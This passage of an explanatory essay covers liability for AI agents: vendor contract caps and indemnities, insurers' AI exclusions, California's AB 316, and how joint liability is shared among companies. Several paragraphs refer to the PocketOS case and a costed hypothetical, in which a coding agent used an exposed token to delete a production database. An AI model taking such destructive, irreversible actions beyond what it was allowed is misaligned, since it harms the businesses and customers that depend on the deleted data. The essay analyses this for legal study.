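| Lost profits and indirect losses | Generally excluded | Generally excluded | Generally excluded |
| Outsiders' claims the vendor will cover | Mainly intellectual property | Mainly intellectual property | Mainly intellectual property |

The companies revise these terms, and large customers can negotiate better ones. The last row describes an indemnity, a promise to defend a customer against someone else's claim and pay the cost. The vendor may have to do this if a publisher sues the furniture shop because its assistant copied a book, but not if the shop's customers make claims over a right of return that the assistant invented. OpenAI's terms also required customers to indemnify the company against claims about the applications they built on its models.

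With invented figures, suppose that a small company pays $500 a month for a coding agent on terms like these. The agent deletes a database, which costs the company $30,000 in repairs and $50,000 in lost profits. The exclusion removes the lost profits, and the cap reduces the rest to

12 × $500 = $6,000,

or 7.5% of the total loss. Even that assumes the company can show that the vendor broke the contract. If the vendor promised only that the service would match its documentation, a destructive choice by the model may not be a breach at all.

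Liability caps have a reasonable purpose. A vendor that charges $500 a month can't know whether the customer's database is worth $1,000 or $10 million, while the customer can find out and pay for backups or insurance. Without a cap, the vendor would have to charge every customer for the risk that the most valuable databases create.

But a cap also reduces the vendor's reason to prevent the damage. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a related problem, in which agents act inside people's accounts on digital platforms. The maker of an agent spends too little on safety because it pays for the safeguards, while some of the harm they prevent would have fallen on others. Suppose that a safeguard costs $3,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm. A maker that would have to pay for only 20% of the harm saves $2,000 by adding the safeguard, so it loses $1,000 overall.

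Their model is theoretical, and they describe its simulations as illustrative. They also propose certification rather than unlimited liability. Under their proposal, a platform couldn't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards on matters such as security and audit records.

Contracts can also leave a company in the middle of the supply chain with most of the loss. PocketOS's customers had a contract with PocketOS but presumably none with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. If PocketOS had promised them a reliable service, it might have owed them more than it could recover from its own suppliers. To protect itself, a small company would need either insurance or a cap on its liability to customers as low as the caps on its suppliers' liability to it.

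The caps don't affect what a consumer can claim under the Product Liability Directive, which forbids companies to contract out of liability to an injured person. They may still affect how companies divide the cost. If the heating manufacturer had paid the model provider only 1,500 euros in the previous year, and a cap at that amount applied to its recourse claim, the family would still receive its 10,000 euros, but the manufacturer would recover 1,500 euros from the provider instead of 6,000.

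### Insurance

Insurance can spread these losses, but some insurers are becoming reluctant to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

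In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point, and permission to exclude a risk doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Meanwhile, other insurers at Lloyd's of London began in 2025 to sell a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses from underperforming AI tools.

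Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. A fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas one driver's mistake causes one accident. The vendor's terms may leave a deployer with the loss, and an exclusion in the deployer's own insurance policy may prevent it from passing that loss on to its insurer.

Blycha and colleagues argue that if deployers are liable however careful they were, and have no practical way to manage or insure the risk, they will be deterred from using agents at all. They have an interest in this argument because they propose their own system of legal controls for agents as the answer, but it is a fair objection to any rule that assumes insurance will be available.

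### California's AB 316

American law on AI liability still consists mostly of older rules and new cases. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes four routes that courts have taken, two of which are relevant here. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot, a judge treated the chatbot as a product. *Mobley v. Workday* concerned software that screened job applicants, and the court applied the law of agency, which covers people and companies that act for others.

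According to Blycha and colleagues, the 2024 ruling in the second case let the applicant's claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Such a ruling does not decide whether Workday discriminated against anybody, so Hilbert goes too far in writing that a company in the case "was held liable".

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. Under this law, a company in Air Canada's position couldn't blame its chatbot as though it were a separate party. The law may also matter in the state's case against OpenAI.

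The statute doesn't make companies automatically liable; a plaintiff still has to prove a legal claim, such as negligence or product liability. The defendant can argue that its AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people were partly or wholly at fault. It can also use any other defence the law allows.

Under AB 316, Cursor couldn't defend itself in a case like PocketOS's by arguing that its agent had acted on its own. But it could still blame the other companies, by arguing that PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and that Railway let the token delete a volume.

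The statute is less certain to apply to Railway, which hadn't developed, modified or used the agent. Its chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", and Railway could probably make the same point either way by arguing that its customer was at fault.

California's rules on sharing damages are also less generous to victims than the European directive's. When several defendants are at fault, each is generally liable for all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain. Suppose that an injured person has $10,000 in medical bills and a court awards another $5,000 for pain. A defendant with 40% of the fault may have to pay

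$10,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $12,000.

The victim has to collect the other $3,000 elsewhere.

### Whether joint liability is fair

A company that is 40% responsible may object to paying 100% of the damages. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives a reason this might be especially unfair in AI. Nobody in the supply chain sees the whole system, so a party that bears the full burden has to answer for things it couldn't know about or control. The paper is about regulatory duties rather than compensation, but the objection applies to both.

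The main reply is that somebody has to bear the loss until the shares are settled, and the victim knew and controlled even less than the companies. The heating manufacturer chose its model provider, and could have tested the model, asked about insurance or picked a company less likely to go bankrupt. The family could do none of these things, and probably didn't know the model provider existed.

That reply is less convincing when the model provider has to pay. A model provider may sell access to thousands of developers who sign up online, and can't examine each one's finances or designs. If a developer goes bankrupt, a model provider with a small share of the responsibility could end up paying almost all of the compensation. Victims would also have a reason to sue the richest company they could connect to the product. The European directive limits this problem by making a component maker liable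 only when its own component is defective.

Companies may also find it hard to agree afterwards on how to share liability. Hilbert thinks courts can already divide it. He separates an AI system into five layers, from the choice of what the model should optimise to oversight after its release, and argues that people make deliberate choices at each layer. In his view, a court can trace those choices and divide liability according to how specific each one was and how foreseeable its results were.

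This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unpredictable model leaves nobody responsible, but it is less helpful for calculating each party's share. All four companies in the PocketOS case made deliberate choices that contributed to the loss, and listing those choices doesn't show whether Railway's missing delay should count for 20% or 60%. Hilbert himself lists the question of who owes what share among the gaps in existing law.

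Courts assign rough percentages in other cases, such as car crashes involving several drivers, even though they cannot measure responsibility precisely. They could do the same with AI, but experts and access to logs might cost more than a small claim is worth. If the technical investigation would cost 20,000 euros, the heating manufacturer might reasonably decide not to pursue the 6,000 euros it could recover. It would then bear the whole loss, despite its legal right to recover part of it.

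A manufacturer that expects this could agree in advance, in its contract with the model provider, that each will pay half of any claim below 50,000 euros without investigating the cause. A company would sometimes pay for a fault that wasn't its own, but this would cost less than finding out which company was responsible.
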